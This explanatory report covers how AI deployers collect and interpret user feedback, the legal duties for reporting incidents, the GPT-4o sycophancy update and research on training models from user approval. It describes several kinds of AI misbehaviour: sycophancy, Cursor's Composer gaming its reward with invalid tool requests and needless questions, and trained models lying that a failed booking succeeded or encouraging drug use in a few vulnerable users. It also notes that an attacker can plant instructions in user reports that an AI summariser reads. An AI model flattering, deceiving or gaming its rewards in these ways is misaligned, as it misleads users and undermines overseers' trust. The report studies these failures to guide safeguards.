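The final review should establish what went wrong, why nobody noticed sooner, and who was affected. The number affected is easy to underestimate. After Claude models had broken into real websites during security tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the records to examine, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The agent had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August only because they were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A search for affected cases can miss some without anyone noticing, just as the original check did. Comparing the number of records searched with an independent count can help catch this.

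### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require companies to report particular kinds of failure:

- In the United States, online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it.
- In the European Union, a company that controls personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned.
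- The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and major disruption of critical infrastructure.
- California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

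The first of these produces by far the most reports. Anthropic alone sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. American law requires providers to report such material once they know about it, but not to search for it, so a provider whose check is switched off has nothing to report.

The data-protection rule is the most likely to apply to a deployer like the shop. If the assistant shows one customer another customer's address, the 72-hour period may start as soon as the shop finds out. The AI-specific duties apply to the companies that develop the models.

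Those duties probably did not cover the events in this section. The faults of 2025 and 2026 made answers worse but caused no known injury and exposed no personal data. The contractor gap removed a safeguard against mass casualties for eleven months, but it led to no known harm, and most of these definitions depend on harm. Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after it closed, in a report whose contents the company largely chose itself. If a law also covered the loss of a major safeguard, regulators would learn of such gaps sooner, though only of those that companies discover.

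## Collecting and interpreting user feedback

Users helped Anthropic find faults that its own tests had missed, but feedback is usually harder to interpret than a sudden wave of complaints. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, too long, or correct but unwelcome, and most users give no feedback.

| Feedback | What it measures | Who tends to give it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
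| Thumbs up or down | Whether one answer pleased or annoyed the user | People with strong reactions, especially bad ones | The reason, and everyone with a mild opinion |
| Star rating | Satisfaction, often with a whole conversation | People who reach the end and will answer a survey | Which answer was at fault |
| Written report | A specific problem in the user's own words | Determined users, and people who feel wronged | Problems that are hard to explain |
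| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Anyone the service asks, though hurried users may guess | Whether either answer is any good |
| Edit | What the user changed before using the answer | People who write or code inside the product | Changes made after copying the text elsewhere |
| Retry | That the user wanted a different answer | People who expect a second attempt to be better | What was wrong with the first |
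| Follow-up complaint | What the user still wants | People willing to keep talking | Everyone who gave up |
| Abandonment | That the user stopped | Satisfied and frustrated users alike | Which of the two they were |

The last four are implicit feedback, although a follow-up complaint can be as direct as a report. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when an answer is bad. Many just repeat or rephrase the request. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Others start a new chat, try a different chatbot, or accept the answer and fix it by hand. If they fix it somewhere else, the service records a conversation that ended after one answer, just as it might if the answer had been perfect.

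The five interviewees with little experience of complex tasks usually gave up, and four of them hadn't known they could give feedback. A service that collects only explicit feedback will therefore get most of it from its more experienced users.

Edits are often the most informative signal, because they contain the user's own correction. But software has to distinguish edits that probably fix a fault, such as a changed database query, from those that may only reflect taste, such as a changed greeting. Companies train on several kinds of feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for GPT-4o, and the coding tool Cursor trains on what users do with its edits.

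### Harm that users don't notice

A parent who asks a chatbot for a paracetamol dose doesn't know the right one, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong answer, let alone report it. A developer may well give a thumbs-up to chatbot-written code for an order-lookup service because it runs the first time, even though it shows customers each other's orders. The flaw may be discovered months later, when nobody connects it with the chatbot.

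Users often don't check AI answers even when they could. One interviewee in Sharma and colleagues' study described looking at the general structure of an answer as "more of a gut check", and another admitted to copying answers without thinking when short of time.

Complaints can fall while answers get worse, because users complain only about errors they notice. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers a day. Users notice 20 of them and complain about one in ten of those they notice, so the service gets two complaints. A new model gives 150 false answers a day, but they are so well written that users notice only 10. The service now gets one complaint, even though the model makes 50% more errors.

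Some users are pleased with harmful answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones in two large collections of chatbot conversations. The praised requests were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused, so training a model on this praise would teach it to refuse less.

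A deployer should run its security and fact checks on a random sample of answers that users praised too, and have experts read some of them.

### Ten complaints and ten compliments

Even when users notice a problem, those who give feedback are not typical of all users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the service receives ten of each. Its dashboard shows 50 per cent approval, although about 91 per cent of its users are satisfied.

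If the company then makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, and 2 per cent of satisfied users click it, approval rises to 67 per cent even though the answers have not improved.

The service could correct for this if it knew *k*, the number of times more likely a dissatisfied user is to respond than a satisfied one:

satisfied users ÷ dissatisfied users = *k* × (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down)

Here *k* is 10, so the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is 10 to 1. But the service records only the clicks, not *k*. If *k* were 1, the same 20 clicks would mean that 50 per cent of users were satisfied, and if it were 2.5, they would mean 71 per cent. Collecting more clicks doesn't help because, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, there are three unknowns (the share of satisfied users and the two response rates) and only two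 counts to work them out from.

Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, tested several corrections on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. By those scores, 62.5 per cent of the answers were good. They hid the scores and simulated users who responded at different rates depending on the topic and on whether the answer was good. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

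Thumbs-up ratings made up 26 per cent of the feedback. Grouping the conversations by topic and giving each topic its proper weight raised the estimated share of satisfied users only to 36 per cent, because dissatisfied users were also over-represented among respondents within each topic. The best method added the rough assumptions that about 7 per cent of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. This raised the estimate to 55 per cent, with a plausible range of 38 to 72 per cent.

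These assumptions can also make the estimate less accurate. When the simulated users responded equally often whether or not they were satisfied, the plain share was off by 2.5 percentage points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. The test involved no real users. Morandi and Viswanathan do cite a live service where feedback suggested 34 per cent quality and the "recovered true quality" was 83 per cent, but this example comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83 per cent seems to be a corrected estimate too.

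Having people grade a random sample is simpler. With 400 graded answers, an estimate of 91 per cent would be accurate to within about 3 points, apart from graders' mistakes. The deployer can then work out *k* from the formula and reuse it until the buttons or the users change. Grading costs money, but it measures the quality of the service directly. User feedback is best used to find particular faults.

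### What Meta learned from its characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account from Meta of using feedback in a large live product. It describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with a public launch in July 2024.

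Its goal was engagement, measured by breadth (how regularly users come back) and depth (how much active users use the product). In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch beat the version they were compared with. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

The team trained small models to predict five reactions to a response:

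- the user continues the conversation within ten minutes
- the user reacts with a "love" emoji
- the user reacts with a thumbs-up
- the user reacts with a thumbs-down
- the user writes feedback.

It ended up using only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, which were the most consistent. Even these had biases that made them unsafe to train on directly.

Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do give one later to the concrete answer it makes possible. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give a long answer immediately instead of asking what the user meant.

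People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The prediction model then learns to associate flattery and pleasantries with approval.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 30 per cent of reactions to one activity are negative but only 10 per cent of reactions to another are, a model can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the activity, without learning which responses are good.

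The prediction models relied too much on how satisfied the user seemed before the reply, so a dull reply to a cheerful user could score higher than an excellent reply to an annoyed one.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, gets a score for each, and is adjusted to score higher. If the score has a flaw, the model tends to learn to exploit it. Nie and colleagues therefore used the two predictions only to help rank samples. For each conversation, a model wrote several candidate replies, a scoring system picked the best one, and the team used it as a training example if its score was high enough.

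Ranking candidate replies limits the damage from biased feedback because it can only choose among replies the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards stranger ones. The candidates also all follow the same conversation, so the activity and the user's earlier mood give none of them an advantage. Ranking can still favour flattery, though, if one candidate is more flattering than the rest.

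The team based its main training score on trained annotators' side-by-side choices, which were also noisy. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training barely improved a scoring model's agreement with a randomly chosen annotator, which stayed at about 60 per cent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the model's accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent, an improvement the team could hardly have detected from single judgements.

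Better data did not prevent over-optimisation. A scoring model trained on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range. A scoring model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

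These signals suit a product whose purpose is conversation, so other deployers have reason to be careful about copying them. A user who replies "No, that's wrong" would register as a success for continuing the conversation, while a customer who gets the right refund policy at the first attempt and leaves would register as a failure. Even for a companion chatbot, engagement doesn't show whether users were better off, since a lonely person may talk for hours to a character that does them no good.

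### Are complaints any use for improving answers?

Two research groups have tested whether a user's follow-up complaint is a better guide than a click to what a model should have written, and they reached different conclusions. The complaint ought to be better because it contains more information.

Liu and colleagues studied user feedback in conversations from LMSYS, whose users were mostly comparing chatbots, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They labelled 109 conversations by hand. Praise was rare, and complaints took four forms: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Later in conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback.

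This seems to conflict with a count that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which only about 4 per cent of a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. This is partly because many of the 109 conversations came from a set already known to contain feedback. Automatic counting also misses a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

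They then took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which the user had complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each original request, one with access to the complaint and one without. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, compared the two. On LMSYS, the answer informed by the complaint won only 48 per cent of the time even when the reward model could see the complaint, and 19 per cent when it could not.

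Finally, they trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the results:

| Model and data | MT-Bench, complaint not used | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint not used | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
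| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of the four comparisons on short questions but worsened them in all four on complex ones. On WildBench, Vicuna even fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that complaints are a good way to understand users but a noisy training signal.

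Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring is at fault. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert four different errors, one at a time, into each of the answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and maths. In one example, Gemini shortened a command for deleting inactive accounts so that the command would delete every account. A model then tried to improve the damaged answer, with or without a simulated complaint. They repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from shared chat logs.

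| Share of faults fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The complaints clearly helped, but a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often preferred the answers written without them. For real complaints, it chose the answer Gemini 3 Flash wrote without the complaint 55 per cent of the time and the one written with it 33 per cent of the time. The rest were ties.

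Such a preference could be reasonable if both answers had fixed the fault, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the informed answer had fixed it and the other had not. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, the judge chose the fixed one in 54.6 per cent of 205 cases with inserted errors and in 34 per cent of 215 cases with real complaints. For the weaker Qwen model's answers to the questions with inserted errors, it chose the fixed one much more often, in 80.8 per cent of cases. The researchers infer that a judge tends to miss the same faults that a similar model couldn't find without help, and that it favours polished answers instead.

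The result for inserted errors is more reliable. When a person checked the automated verdicts on whether an answer had fixed the fault, agreement was high for inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but poor for real complaints (0.24). The measure for real complaints also depends on whether an answer did what the user wanted, which favours the answer whose writer had seen the complaint.

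The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, automated scoring often ranked answers written without the complaint higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a good reason to distrust that ranking, but they didn't train a model on the complaints, so they haven't shown that the losses on WildBench weren't real. Those losses could come from the judge, since GPT-4 would be less able to detect faults in complex answers, or equally from the complaints themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan, and 48 per cent remained. Liu and colleagues had no such filter. Settling the question would require training a model on filtered complaints and scoring the results against known correct answers.

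After repairing a reported fault, a deployer should test whether that fault is gone rather than rely on a model's general preference between the old and new answers.

### Asking for a reason

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared complaints that gave different amounts of detail. The share of errors that Qwen3-8B fixed rose by 10 percentage points when it was told only that its answer was wrong, by 17 when it was told what the problem was, and by 32 when it was told how to fix it. A thumbs-down button should therefore open a short list of reasons, such as "false", "unsafe" and "ignored my instructions", with space for a comment.

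A better interface can elicit more detailed feedback. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, or discuss with the model what they wanted changed. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another. With the new interface, the share of their feedback that was specific enough to act on rose from 66 to 91 per cent, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. But their feedback did not become significantly clearer, and nine of the twenty felt that the burden of getting the feedback right was still on them. It makes sense to offer such tools to people who want them and keep single-click feedback for everyone else.

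### Attaching the response and its version

A report such as "It gave me the wrong price yesterday" is nearly useless if nobody can find the answer it refers to. The software should attach the exact text the user saw, the conversation before it, and the log entry, which shows the versions in use and whether the answer was a fallback. Users should know that staff may read the conversation if they submit a report.

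Feedback also goes out of date. In a test at Meta, training on prompts from conversations with the newest version instead of older ones increased engagement depth by 10.6 per cent. A complaint about an older version may describe a fault that no longer exists, so developers should rerun the request on the current version before trying to fix the fault.

### Sending safety reports to the right people

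A company can average complaints about tone, but one credible report that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose is enough to justify an investigation. If 2 reports in 1,000 concern a danger to someone, an average will hide them. A sensible arrangement sends:

- threats to life, and reports of child abuse material, to trained reviewers at once
- security flaws to the security team
- exposed personal data to whoever handles breaches, since a legal deadline may already be running
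- factual errors to someone who can check the source and correct it
- matters of taste to the statistics.

When routing feedback, software should consider the reason the user picks and also scan the comment and the attached answer for signs of danger, because someone in distress may choose "other". At Meta, reports about a character can trigger a human review.

### Coordinated and malicious feedback

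Because so few people respond, a small group can distort the results. In the earlier example, 20 fake thumbs-down clicks would cut approval from 50 to 25 per cent. An organised group might try to stop a chatbot from discussing a political subject, or might praise answers it should have refused to give. Morandi and Viswanathan's correction assumes honest feedback, and they leave organised manipulation as an open problem.

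Some precautions are easy to implement. The service can count only one vote per account for each answer, limit the weight of any one account or group of new accounts, and look for bursts of similarly worded reports. It can also compare the feedback with its graded random sample, which a campaign can't easily influence. If complaints triple while the grades stay the same, different people are probably complaining.

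The text of a user report is untrusted input, like a web page. If a language model summarises reports for staff, an attacker can submit one that instructs the model to ignore the other reports. Feedback, in any amount, should not lead to a looser safety check or a retrained model until a person has reviewed the change.

A burst of similar reports can come from an attack or from real users reporting the same problem. For example, forty nurses at one hospital may complain within an hour, in nearly the same words, because a colleague warned them all about a wrong dose. Someone should read a few of the reports before the software discards them.

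## Using feedback to change models and checks

After a reviewer confirms a complaint, the fix may take from an hour to several months, depending on what has to change. The times below are rough.

| Change | Usual time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule or the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Other answers get worse |
| Add a regression test, which repeats an old failure to see whether it has come back | Hours | It covers only the exact case reported |
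| Move a threshold | Days | False positives rise on unrelated topics |
| Retrain a guard model | Weeks to months | The guard learns the wrong distinction |
| Retrain the generative model | Usually weeks to months | Behaviour changes everywhere |

### One complaint about a dose

A parent reports that the health chatbot recommended "two teaspoonfuls" of paracetamol syrup for a child and never mentioned the daily maximum. A pharmacist reads the attached answer and confirms that it broke the dosage rule. The check passed the answer because it looks for a figure followed by "mg" or "ml", and the answer contained neither.

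The quickest fix is to widen the pattern to include numbers written as words and household measures. An engineer tries this on yesterday's logs and finds that it also flags recipes for rehydration drinks, which measure sugar in teaspoons, so the final version also requires the name of a medicine nearby. The engineer can also tell the model to give every dose in millilitres with a daily maximum. Both edits can go live the same afternoon, but even a short instruction needs testing. Anthropic's request for shorter answers in Claude Code lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

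The regression test has two parts. The first feeds the faulty answer to the check, which must flag it. The engineer also runs this part on the old check to confirm that the old check fails. Variants such as "a couple of spoonfuls" test whether the fix covers more than one phrase, and the rehydration recipe tests whether the check now blocks safe answers.

The second part asks the model the parent's question about 100 times. With only 20 runs, a fault that affects 5 per cent of answers would be missed more than a third of the time. Both parts run before every later release. If someone simplifies the pattern in future, the test fails and the release stops.

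The deployer's guard model also gave the answer a score of 0.62, below the threshold of 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught it. But suppose a replay of last month's logs shows that the lower threshold would flag 4,000 more responses. Reviewers read 200 of them and find 3 violations, which suggests about 60 in total, or about 66 false flags for each violation. That rate may be acceptable if flagged answers are redrafted, but not if they are blocked. One complaint is also weak evidence for a change that affects every topic the guard covers.

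Retraining the guard requires hundreds of confirmed failures, each paired with a similar but acceptable answer. Without that contrast, the guard may start to treat whole topics as safe, as happened in an early attempt to correct HaloGuard 2.0. The deployer should also keep some of the variants out of the training data, because testing the guard on variants it was trained on would measure only memorization. The work is slow; Anthropic, for example, announced its revised biology classifier about two months after it released Fable 5.

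Retraining the generative model addresses the cause, which is the model's tendency to leave out warnings. Usually only the company that trains the model can do this, so the deployer sends that company the report and waits. The deployer should keep the widened pattern in place meanwhile, and probably afterwards, since running it takes almost no computation.

### How approval becomes a reward

Developers can turn a single complaint into one corrected example, or use a large number of clicks as a reward signal, which is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise.

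Developers first collect responses that users did or didn't approve of and train a reward model to predict approval. They need the reward model because users haven't rated the new responses that the generative model writes during training. The reward model scores these responses for reinforcement learning. Developers usually combine several rewards, for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and give each one a weight.

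Suppose a user has put £10,000 in an account that pays 5 per cent a year, and tells the chatbot that the money will double in ten years. The correct answer is that it will grow to about £16,300, and that doubling takes a little over 14 years. A flattering answer agrees and praises the user's head for money. The total reward is

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × thumbs

where *w* is the weight on predicted thumbs-up.

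| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Thumbs | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The ranking reverses once *w* exceeds about 0.23. The helpfulness and safety scores are the same in every column, and the flattering answer ranks higher only because the thumbs score outweighs them.

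The size of the effect also depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards, since developers normally limit how far it can move from its earlier version. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls this push optimisation pressure and writes it as *β*. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. For any two answers to the same prompt, the standard formula is

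new odds = old odds × *e*^(*β* × difference in reward)

If the model originally gave the flattering answer 10 per cent of the time, and that answer's reward is 0.04 higher, the share rises to 14 per cent when *β* is 10, 45 per cent when it is 50, and 86 per cent when it is 100.

The weights in this example come from Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, although they applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three for every answer. They worked on Meta's general chatbot and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. About one reply in a thousand did. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

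| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Goodbyes increased because users tend to give hearts, like thumbs-up, at the end of a chat, and replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

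The reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. Han and colleagues say in their summary that helpfulness and safety held up, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness. Meta's team for AI characters was more cautious and used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies.

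### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a much more public failure with thumbs data. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy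 worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, showed no problems. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone. But OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

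OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and removed the cause.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The fuller account, published on 2 May, promised to:

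- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

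The Decoder later reported, summarising a New York Times investigation, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to its summary, users had returned to this version more often in the A/B test, and management approved it to prioritise engagement. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the warning was not part of the formal process.

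The problem began before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a flood of emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

### Is user feedback really to blame?

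Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that models can become sycophantic long before anyone trains them on preferences. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. A model first learns to continue text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour the kinds of answer that judges preferred. The three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disputed it, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image.

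Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. The training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged.

These results don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs signal as a cause of sycophancy, because the open models learned from preference datasets and not from ChatGPT users' clicks. Example answers can also come from existing models, as some of OpenAI's do, so part of the sycophancy in the earlier stage may be inherited from those models. But removing thumbs data from training would probably not produce a model free of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues argue that developers need to curate the data at every stage. Preference data can also encourage sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites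 a study of 11 models, which found that preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's self-image. The models in that study endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases.

Using thumbs-up ratings to change a model is risky. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of persecution or writing all of their messages to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

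They also looked for signs of actual harm. Ratings were again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements, often with signs of regret. A thumbs-down can therefore warn a company about harm that users recognise, but users who have come to believe something false may reward the model for it. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

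The same researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's standard preference models, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, had the same bias. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, they generated up to 32 responses and selected the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more responses barely changed the share of harmful ones. So the preference model was less biased than raw clicks would suggest, but it gave little protection against harmful responses.

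In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models on good and bad ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure led to worse ratings.

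In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2 per cent of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use or violence, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A test on 100 typical users would include about two of them, so the average result would look excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

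Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the trained model replaced its lies with a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking at all. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and the models were small even for 2024, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

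### Cursor retrains every five hours

Coding seems better suited to this kind of training because a developer can see whether a program works. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the coding company Cursor described in March 2026 how it trains its Composer model on data from live use. Cursor had already used the method for its autocomplete tool, Tab, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next.

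*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor repeatedly updates its model using feedback from users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs tests, including its own benchmark of real programming tasks, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards apply to the version that produced the answers and become less useful as the model changes.

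In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the method produced modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and delay by 10.3 per cent.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. It reads files and runs commands by sending requests to tools, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid request. Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

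The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some of these questions would have been sensible, but asking never earned a lower reward than editing. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

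A model can raise the share of its edits that users keep while giving them fewer useful edits. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90 per cent, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half. Users keep 82 of the 100. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share kept rises to 90 per cent, but users get only 72 useful edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users have work to do and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted trick is in effect a bug report.

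Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks that work only in the simulation. Real users helped expose GPT-4o's flattery within days of its full release, after offline tests had missed it.

But the argument is circular, because it takes for granted that the reward captures what users want. A developer who hadn't noticed the privacy flaw in the order-lookup service would keep the code, so training would reward it. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of an edit. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days, perhaps before anyone found the flaw. Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, for catching the needless questions.

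Cursor uses simulated coding sessions as well as feedback from users. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main training phase that rewards the model for correct, concise code in these sessions. When staff saw the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, they added rewards to discourage such habits. Separate evaluations cover code quality, ambiguous requests and questions that should not lead to an edit. The last two could show whether the model asks too many questions or too few, but security flaws would need a separate test.

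### Safeguards for training on feedback

Safety and accuracy should be minimum requirements that user approval cannot offset. In the savings example, a helpfulness minimum of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer however heavily thumbs were weighted. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A minimum is only reliable if the score it uses is accurate, so code should check anything it can calculate, such as compound interest. The output checks on the live service should also differ from the judges used in training, because the model may have learned to get past those judges.

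Developers need held-out evaluations (ones they never use for training) that target the failures feedback encourages. One useful test is to ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who states a false belief, and compare the answers. Developers should also simulate lonely, credulous or distressed users and report those results separately from the average. Someone must have the authority to stop a release because of these results, or because experienced testers think the model seems wrong.

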